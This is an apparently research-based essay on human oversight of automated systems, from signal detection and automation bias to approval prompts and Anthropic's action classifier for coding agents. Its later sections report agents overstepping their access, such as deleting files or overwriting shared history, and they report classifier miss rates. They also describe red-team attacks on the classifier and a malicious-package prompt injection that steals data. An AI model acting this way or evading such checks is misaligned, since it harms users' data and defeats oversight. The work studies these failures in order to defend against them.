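d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln(harmless cases per harmful case × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Rare faults call for a high threshold, and costly misses call for a low one. If harm becomes ten times rarer and a miss ten times as costly, the best threshold does not move. The next table applies the formula to the red light, keeping d′ and the base rate the same.

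| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Harmful actions caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 99,900 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 18 | 7 |
| 100 times | 75 | 1,220 |
| 590 times | 90 | 4,995 |
| 10,000 times | 99 | 24,900 |

The original settings are therefore right only if a harmful action is about 590 times as bad as a needless interruption. That ratio may be far too low for deleting a company's database and is far too high for misnaming a file, so using one threshold for every kind of action makes little sense. The formula also assumes that the overseer takes every red light equally seriously, but people who see mostly false alarms tend not to.

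Landy points out that airport baggage screeners face the same conflict. Bombs are extremely rare, which favors a high threshold, but missing one is a disaster, which favors a low one. He cites evidence that people choose their thresholds badly when one kind of case is much more common than the other. People also make too little use of automated aids. An overseer who inspects actions herself should need less evidence to refuse an action when the light is red and more when it is green. According to earlier research cited in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), people shift their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough.

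### Applying the theory to oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight of high-risk systems depends on people reliably detecting errors, and they propose measuring this with signal detection theory. They separate a person's sensitivity (d′) from response bias, the tendency to report an error given the same apparent evidence. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because someone who cannot tell good outputs from bad needs better information, while someone who can but rarely objects may need different instructions or more authority.

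Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors. These are harder to score than inaccurate outputs, such as a wrong diagnosis, because someone must first choose a standard of fairness. A lender that approves equal shares of two groups meets one common standard, but it may fail another if equally creditworthy applicants in the two groups have different chances of a loan. In that case, an overseer who objects has detected an error by the second standard and raised a false alarm by the first. The paper proposes a framework but does not test it, so it does not show how well people detect either kind of error.

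Accuracy alone can hide a change in the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory to compare two styles of AI support, one that recommends an answer and one that helps people weigh hypotheses. The second style left people's thresholds close to where they were without AI, a difference that measures of overall performance do not reveal.

Chen and colleagues found a larger shift in their language-model overseers when they varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its recommendation. The reviews that exposed any error stayed in view, and the overseers caught at least 99% of the errors however detailed the claim was. But each step up in detail raised the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by about 44%. The most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, while the two Anthropic models barely changed.

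The paper concludes that the claims moved the threshold towards rejection. That is plausible, but d′ is hard to estimate when detection is near 100%, so the overseers may also have become worse at telling correct recommendations from flawed ones. The result also comes from models judging restaurants, and people may react differently.

### The value of a second signal

If one light is wrong too often, an obvious remedy is to add another. How much the second light helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes:

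*I*(*X*; *Y*<sub>1</sub>, *Y*<sub>2</sub>) = *I*(*X*; *Y*<sub>1</sub>) + *I*(*X*; *Y*<sub>2</sub> | *Y*<sub>1</sub>)

The last term is the information the second signal adds about harm once the first is known. If the second light copies the first, that term is zero. If it has the same 90% and 5% rates but makes its mistakes independently, the two lights together carry 0.0067 bits, almost twice as much as one. Both turn red for 81 of the 100 harmful actions and about 250 of the harmless ones, so about a quarter of the actions with two red lights are harmful. With only one light, 1.8% of the actions that turn it red are harmful. Both lights stay green for only one of the 100 harmful actions.

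Two different programs can still share mistakes. Suppose both lights rely on the agent's description of each action. If the first light misses ten harmful actions, and the descriptions of eight of them omit the harmful part, the second light will probably miss those eight too. An agent's summary and the tests it writes for its own code can also share mistakes, because one misunderstanding can affect both. Anthropic's classifier partly avoids this problem by ignoring the agent's explanations. A separate monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can then catch bad intentions that the commands don't reveal, and the classifier can catch dangerous commands even when the reasoning looks innocent.

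An overseer's own judgment can serve as the second signal, but only if the overseer doesn't abandon it after seeing the first. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The AI's advice was right 90% of the time in the first of four blocks, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, and the accuracy of these first answers held steady. Yet in the last block their final answers were 52% correct, compared with 65% for participants who saw the advice first.

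Yes-or-no advice that is always wrong is as informative as advice that is always right, provided the person receiving it knows to reverse it. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. The last block also paired heart sounds with mismatched images, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the bad advice alone.

One way to keep the two judgments independent is to collect them separately and combine them without asking the person to revise an answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this improves accuracy compared with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and the person decides. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (2022) proposes giving users both independent evidence that a particular output is wrong and warnings that the system is unreliable in a particular case. The participants who judged the heart sounds first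 had such evidence, but no warning to trust their own ears over the AI.

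## How do people behave when the system they watch is nearly always right?

An observer's d′ and threshold change during work, especially over a long stretch in which nothing goes wrong, although signal detection theory treats both as constant.

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before he began to miss them. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test for this, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved around a blank dial one small step per second. Twelve times each half hour, at irregular intervals, it took a double-length step, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 15% of the double-length steps in the first half hour of a two-hour session and about a quarter or more in each half hour after that.

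Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth prevented it by giving observers half an hour's rest after each half hour of watching, or by telling them immediately about each hit and miss. A developer who oversees a coding agent can take breaks, but she can't be told about an error she missed until someone notices it.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) applied this research to factories and flight decks. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that basic monitoring must rely on audible alarms, which leaves open who will notice when the alarms fail. Her claim is stronger than Mackworth's figures support, since his observers still caught nearly three-quarters of the double steps at the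 end. But they had 24 to catch every hour, while a well-run plant may go months without a serious fault.

Attention was only part of her argument. Engineers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people with the tasks they could not automate. They install a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot do this in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Keeping a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

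The operator also loses the skills she would need to take over. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a process by hand came in up to half an hour early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who steps in suddenly has no such preparation and little recent practice. The most successful systems, which rarely require anyone to intervene, may therefore need the most spending on operator training.

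*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that doctors lose skill after they start working with AI. It covered four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

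### Constant automation goes unwatched

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how a system's reliability affects how people monitor it. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in detail. Each of 24 adults used a joystick to keep a symbol on a target and managed the fuel in two tanks, while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a gauge drifted from its centre. Usually the computer detected the drift, lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed the drift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the problem and press a key.

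For some participants, the computer caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9. Participants did about equally well in the first block whichever computer they had. In all eleven later blocks, those with the alternating computer caught more of the faults it missed than those with a constant one did, and after the fourth block they caught over 80%. The averages were 82% with the alternating computer and 33% with the constant one, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey.

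Oddly, people whose constant computer caught only 9 faults every ten minutes, leaving seven for them to handle, neglected the gauges about as much as people whose computer caught 14 and left two. The computer's consistency seems to have lulled them, though an experiment this small could have missed a moderate effect of how reliable the computer was. When the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the people used to a constant computer improved but did not catch up with the others.

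Participants neglected the gauges only when they had another task. Otherwise, they detected the computer's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. A developer who answers her mail while an agent works is closer to the participants who also had the joystick task.

### Following the aid against the instruments

Participants in that experiment could only miss things, but those in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) could also act on bad advice. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in full. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulation in which 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, each required them to press a particular button. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always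 right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag (omission errors), while students without an aid missed only 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (commission errors), although the correct answer was on the screen. Only one of them followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

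On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They followed it even though they underrated it, so blind faith does not explain their behavior.

Even so, the students with the aid scored higher overall, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7 for those without it. That was barely better than the aid would have done alone, since a student who obeyed it every time and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88. The students made up for about six of the aid's twelve errors but made about five of their own on events the aid had got right.

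Airline pilots made similar errors in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998), in which the automation falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no sign of fire. Some of them later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared, so a pilot's account of what he checked is poor evidence that he checked it.

### Rare targets

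People also miss rare things when they are looking straight at them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned to give up quickly, and they spent less time searching a picture without a tool than they took, on average, to find one.

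Later experiments by Wolfe's group found no loss of sensitivity (d′). The volunteers had raised their threshold for reporting a target, which would be the right response to rare targets if a miss were no worse than a false alarm.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a less worrying explanation for why people miss rare targets in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They suspected that people got so used to pressing "no" that they pressed it before they had finished looking. When volunteers could take back their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then showed that many misses remained in harder searches even when people could correct themselves. Both explanations probably hold to some extent, and neither is reassuring for a developer, who cannot take back her approval once a command has deleted the files.

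The effect also appears in hospitals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a screening clinic, where only a few images in a thousand show cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

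### Alarms that are usually false

When real faults are rare, even a good alarm system produces mostly false alarms. In their 1997 review *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common reason people neglect automation. They put much of the blame on designers who ignore the base rate of faults when setting the alarm threshold.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten volunteers answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a habit called probability matching. When only a quarter of alarms are true, someone who answers a quarter of them without being able to tell which are real ignores, on average, three-quarters of the real faults.

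Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive care beds in 31 days. They judged 89% of the 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms they examined to be false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital, where 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses responded more slowly the more of these alarms they had heard in the previous two hours.

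False alarms do not always have this effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of a possible collision. Nearly half were false, yet the controllers who got more false alerts were no more likely to ignore an alert. A controller can check an alert on the radar screen almost at once, whereas a nurse may have to walk down a corridor. The effort of checking each alarm may therefore matter as much as how many are false.

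### Evidence from AI advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) has since shown both benefits and drawbacks of giving pathologists advice from a modern AI system. It further analysed the team's experiment in which pathologists estimated tumour cells, then repeated the task with AI advice two weeks later. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Its advice still reduced the pathologists' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit.

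The results look different when estimates are judged by whether they fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of genetic test requires. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, experts switched to the AI's side of that line, correcting an error 29 times and abandoning a correct answer 38 times. The study reports those 38 cases as a 7% rate of automation bias. That rate counts estimates where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. However, some experts would have changed their minds after two weeks anyway, and nobody repeated the task without AI to show how many.

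The new analysis concerns anchoring, the tendency of a person's estimate to shift toward a number they have seen. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. On average, the expert's estimate got a weight of 0.55 and the AI's got 0.44, close to the equal weights that would make sense for two independent and equally good sources. But the AI's estimate still influenced experts when it was wrong, though less strongly. A ten-second limit raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48.

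More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. Experts who felt sure of an AI-assisted answer tended to have relied more on the AI, so their confidence was not evidence that they had resisted its influence.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan received six written cases and advice from a version of ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors. All 44 doctors had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output.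 No group worked without AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy. It describes the evidence as early and cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct an error when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Approving an agent's work usually takes one click, while rejecting it means explaining what is wrong, so the difference in effort also favours approval.

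### Do experts at work behave differently?

Many experiments on automation bias recruit people who have no stake in the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays small sums for short tasks, to do things like predict whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested people with professional knowledge on tasks that were not part of their jobs. The bias was much weaker in studies that gave professionals a task from their real work, and these included all four studies that found no bias.

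Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the reported bias comes from participants who have no reason to review the advice properly. This is plausible because crowd workers earn more by finishing sooner. But a count of 13 studies cannot show whether the bias comes from participants' motivation, their knowledge or the task. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to make predictions about the future, which are harder to check than diagnoses.

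Specialists also showed strong bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. No patient depended on these ratings, so the radiologists may have taken less care than they would at work. Still, wrong advice swayed the pilots, pathologists and radiologists even though they all knew their subject. Expertise seems to weaken automation bias without removing it, so rates from crowd workers probably overstate how often professionals follow wrong advice.

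### When it makes sense not to check

An operator can miss an error without being careless. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that an operator with several things to watch should look at a reliable one only occasionally. She will sometimes miss a fault even if she divides her attention as well as possible. A researcher who calls her complacent has to show that she looked less often than the best possible schedule required, and few experiments do.

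The same reasoning applies to a single check. Ignoring the cost of false alarms, a check is worth making if

chance of a fault × chance that the check catches it × cost of missing it > cost of the check

Suppose a developer needs two minutes to check one of her agent's actions properly, and that such a check catches 80% of faults. The next table gives invented but plausible figures for three kinds of fault, including the working time lost when she misses one.

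| Fault | Frequency | Cost of a miss | Average saving per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misnamed file | 1 in 50 actions | 5 minutes | 0.08 minutes |
| Broken web page | 1 in 100 | 1 hour | 0.48 minutes |
| Leaked customer records | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 hours | 48 minutes |

Checking is worthwhile because of the possible leak, which accounts for almost 99% of the expected saving. If misnamed files and broken pages were the only possible faults, checking would take two minutes and save about half a minute, so she would do better to let the agent run and repair the damage afterwards.

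Experience will probably lead her to the opposite conclusion, that checking wastes her time. After 1,000 actions, she has seen about 20 misnamed files and 10 broken pages, and there is a 90% chance that no leak has occurred. If she checked every action, she spent 2,000 minutes and saved about 560. Her conclusion would be reasonable, and nine out of ten developers in her position would share it. However, 1,000 actions without a leak are statistically compatible with a leak rate as high as three in 1,000, thirty times the rate in the table, so they do not even show that leaks are rare.

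The developer may also bear only a small part of the harm. If a leak harms her a thousandth as much as it harms the company and its customers, her average saving from the check falls from 48 minutes to about three seconds. It is then rational for her to skip the check, even though this is very bad for everyone else.

The assumption that she catches 80% of faults is also doubtful, given how Wolfe's volunteers performed on rare targets. Checking for leaks would still be worthwhile if she caught only 5% of them, but 19 out of 20 would get through. At that rate, stopping the agent from copying customer records at all makes more sense than asking her to look harder. Where she does check, she should choose actions by how much damage they could do, since how often the agent has been wrong so far is a poor guide.

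### Remedies with measured effects

Varying the computer's reliability had the largest effect of any change described here, but nobody would make a good system less reliable just to keep its operator alert. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures because the operator would stop trusting the system. She cited a study in which people with a computer aid did worse than people without one, because those with the aid still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

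A safer approach is to give the work back to the person for a while. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a similar idea in the cockpit simulation and found that people were better at catching the computer's failures after watching the gauges without its help for ten minutes.

Training works better when people experience a failure than when they only hear about one. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who saw it make wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. When Skitka and her colleagues taught students about automation bias, the students made fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. Working in pairs did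 not help them. The Pakistani doctors' 20 hours of training did not make them immune, though the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

The evidence on whether accountability reduces errors is mixed. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer errors of both omission and commission. The same manipulation had no significant effect on the pilots that Mosier and colleagues tested. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. Perhaps professional pilots already feel as responsible as an experimenter could make them feel. Or careful pilots may simply describe themselves as accountable, in which case asking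 for more accountability would change nothing.

In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several remedies for errors in searches for rare targets, and most of them failed. One that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and volunteers learned at once whether they had been right. The volunteers then kept a better threshold when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. This method avoids Bainbridge's objection because the practice cases were separate from the real ones. An overseer of software agents could practise in the same way on recorded actions with known faults, although a dangerous command is harder to recognise than a weapon in a suitcase.

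## Do approval prompts stop dangerous actions by AI agents?

An agent that sends an approval prompt waits for the overseer's answer before acting, so she can still stop a dangerous action. But she may have to spot one dangerous request among hundreds of harmless ones, usually from only a line or two of code for each.

### What the prompt leaves out

A typical prompt shows the command that the agent wants to run and offers a few possible answers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for permission to run a line of code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error message if it didn't, made the replacement and searched the file for both words. The user had to work out from the code that its effect was to change one word.

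One of the options approved the command and told Codex not to ask again about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. A user who chose it would also have lost the chance to refuse later edits of the same kind.

Short commands can hide even more. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. `cargo build` compiles a program, but it can also run scripts from outside packages that the program uses. A malicious script could read the user's key for logging in to other computers, and the approval prompt would look just as ordinary.

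Even an expert who understands every word of a command may not know what it will do. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an agent wants to run `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and compiles the program again. The same command is harmless in one project and dangerous in another, so nobody who sees only the command can tell the two cases apart. In the paper's tests, automated approvers that relied on text blocked both dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts. Approvers that predicted a command's effects allowed less harm but raised as many false alarms. Only approvers that used the observed effects reduced both harm and false alarms.

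Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, and judged that user approval contributed to the misuse in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show enough information for the user to make an informed decision (a few reports involved both). People tend to publish such reports when something has gone wrong, so the counts illustrate ways that approval fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

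### The planted-command experiment

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic measured the detection rate by planting dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

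The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

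The decline is consistent with habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal that keeps repeating without consequence. But the testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. Habituation explains that only if they were already used to such prompts, which is possible for professional software testers. Preventing the decline within a session would still leave a detection rate of about 17%, so showing fewer prompts can't be the whole remedy.

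### What a person adds to the classifier

If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught 6. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people too. However, Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, and a few that came up repeatedly could also produce the gap. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone, but every tester would have to answer every prompt to catch the six extra commands.

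This calculation assumes that the person and the classifier can each stop an action alone. If the person could instead overrule the classifier, and approved blocked commands as readily as the testers approved unmarked ones, the two together would stop only 137 commands, or 13%. People would surely take more care over a command that a classifier had just blocked, but the study didn't test this.

The testers may have refused so few commands because they could not recognise the danger or because they were very reluctant to object. Their false-alarm rate would help show which, but Anthropic does not report it. Ordinary users of Claude Code refuse 3% of requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8. The classifier's d′ would be about 3.9 if its false-alarm rate was the 0.4% that Anthropic measured in earlier tests.

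These figures are rough because they combine rates from different settings. But with a d′ of 0.8, a tester would have to refuse about two-thirds of the harmless commands to catch 89% of the dangerous ones. Telling people to refuse more often would therefore make the agent nearly unusable before it became safe.

### How far the result carries over to real work

Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. It also chose clearly dangerous commands, the kind its classifier is meant to block.

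The testers had little reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted. The vendor recorded what they clicked, and some may have noticed the danger but approved anyway because they knew they were in a test environment. A developer protecting her own customers' data would probably refuse more than 13.6%. But real dangerous commands are rarer than one per session and often less blatant, and the experiments on rare targets suggest she would miss more of them as a result. The 13.6% is good evidence that prompts can fail badly, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often they fail at work.

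Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with the classifier. The classifier looked safer, as it had in the experiment, but the gap was far smaller. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. It also relied on a model to grade the sessions.

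Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that the classifier was better than constant prompts, but added that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test.

### Approval in everyday use

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect overseer who refused only dangerous requests would approve 99.9%. Real users refuse 3%, which is thirty times as many, so most of their refusals would have to be for reasons other than safety.

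The developer survey by Wu and colleagues suggests the other reasons. Asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% of developers said that it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to watch mainly for work they don't want. That may explain why Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, since they can see from a plan whether the agent has understood the task. Some may reject a safe plan as a matter of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous actions, but it is evidence against the idea that people approve everything.

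The approval rate also leaves out the prompts that users have switched off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

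Wu and colleagues asked developers how they handle approval prompts for seven kinds of action, and 64% said they often approve at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often do this for at least one kind, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance.

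Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For six of the seven kinds of action, developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers.

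These are self-reports from a single survey, and the causes could run in several directions. For example, people who approve freely may run into more incidents and so know of more. One habit, inspecting the list of changed lines, did go with closer scrutiny of several risky kinds of action. Developers who do this may simply be more careful, or seeing a concrete change may give them something to judge, which the text of a command often doesn't.

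### Browser warnings and data permissions

Web browsers and phones asked people for permission long before coding agents did. Research cited by Wu and colleagues found that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, and that they may not understand the permission requests they are shown. Agents seem likely to make both problems worse. A browser warns about unsafe sites only occasionally and gives a reason for concern, whereas an agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, with prompts that look much the same whether or not the command is safe.

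Another team, Wu, Yang and colleagues, studied permission to share personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They recruited 205 people online and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant, which would use tools such as a travel booking service on their behalf. In each of 20 scenarios, participants decided which data the assistant could share. They could allow or refuse, and either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time. In five scenarios, the assistant also requested data the task did not need. Every question included a warning that this could happen.

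Participants overshared much more often than they withheld something necessary. Nobody made the right choice for every item of data, and only 3% never overshared. Participants shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and still shared it 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. Much of the oversharing therefore came from not knowing what the task required, which participants could not have learned by reading the prompt more closely. The scenarios were imaginary, though, and no real data was at stake.

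The researchers then built a model to predict each person's decisions, so that an assistant could ask less often. It matched the person's permanent choices 85% of the time. When it had to be more confident before answering, it matched 94% of the time but could answer only about a quarter of the requests, and would leave the rest to the user. These figures measure agreement with the user, so a model could score perfectly by copying someone who overshares.

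### How often automated approval fails

Claude Code's classifier instead assesses whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), automated approval has been the default for terminal sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283.

In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier missed about 6% to 17% of dangerous actions, depending on the kind of action. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, design attacks against the classifier. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret so that Anthropic could not prepare for them. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

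An independent test produced a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to cancel "my stale job" on a computer cluster where several jobs had similar names. They judged whether each of the 253 actions the agent attempted was safe. The permission system let through 81% of the unsafe ones.

| Dangerous actions | Number | Share missed |
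|---|---|---|
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | Not stated | 7% |
| Commands planted in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of agents overstepping at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Unsafe actions after ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81% |

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% figure with rates from everyday use, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The figure also includes edits to project files, which bypass the classifier. They tested one model in April 2026, and Anthropic has since described further changes to the classifier. Even so, the miss rates in the table vary too widely for any single rate to describe the classifier. It does well when the command itself looks dangerous but poorly when the danger depends on what the user meant.

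Anthropic's review of dangerous actions that its classifier allowed supports the same conclusion. In most cases, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Some attacks could get past both the classifier and a person. Willison imagines a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests, using a program that also steals data. The command would look like a normal step, and he doubts that any version of the classifier could stop it. Anthropic reports that, in a test it commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models through hidden instructions succeeded, but Willison wants more independent confirmation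 before he believes it has solved the problem.

### Reasons to keep asking

The best argument for prompts is that they ask for the user's consent. The classifier has to infer what the user agreed to, whereas the user knows which of several similar jobs she wanted to cancel. Nobody has tested whether people would do better than the classifier on ambiguous requests, but they would have the information it lacks, provided that the prompt named the job and its owner. Preferences also vary. In the permissions study by Wu and colleagues, participants largely agreed about sharing their music history but disagreed strongly about account credentials and employment details, so no single rule would have suited them all. The researchers want to automate most permission decisions, but they still consider permissions indispensable to users' control.

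Accountability is another reason, because a prompt records who authorised an action. Mitchell and colleagues note that policymakers and companies rely on human oversight to comply with the law as well as to prevent harm. The European Union's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to interpret and override their output. But a recorded click on `python3 setup.py` does not show that the developer knew, or could have known, what the command would do. Mitchell and colleagues object that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to carry it out. A prompt may then be more useful for assigning blame than for preventing harm. Even the record is often missing, since only 20% of the developers in the survey said they log or audit their agents' actions.

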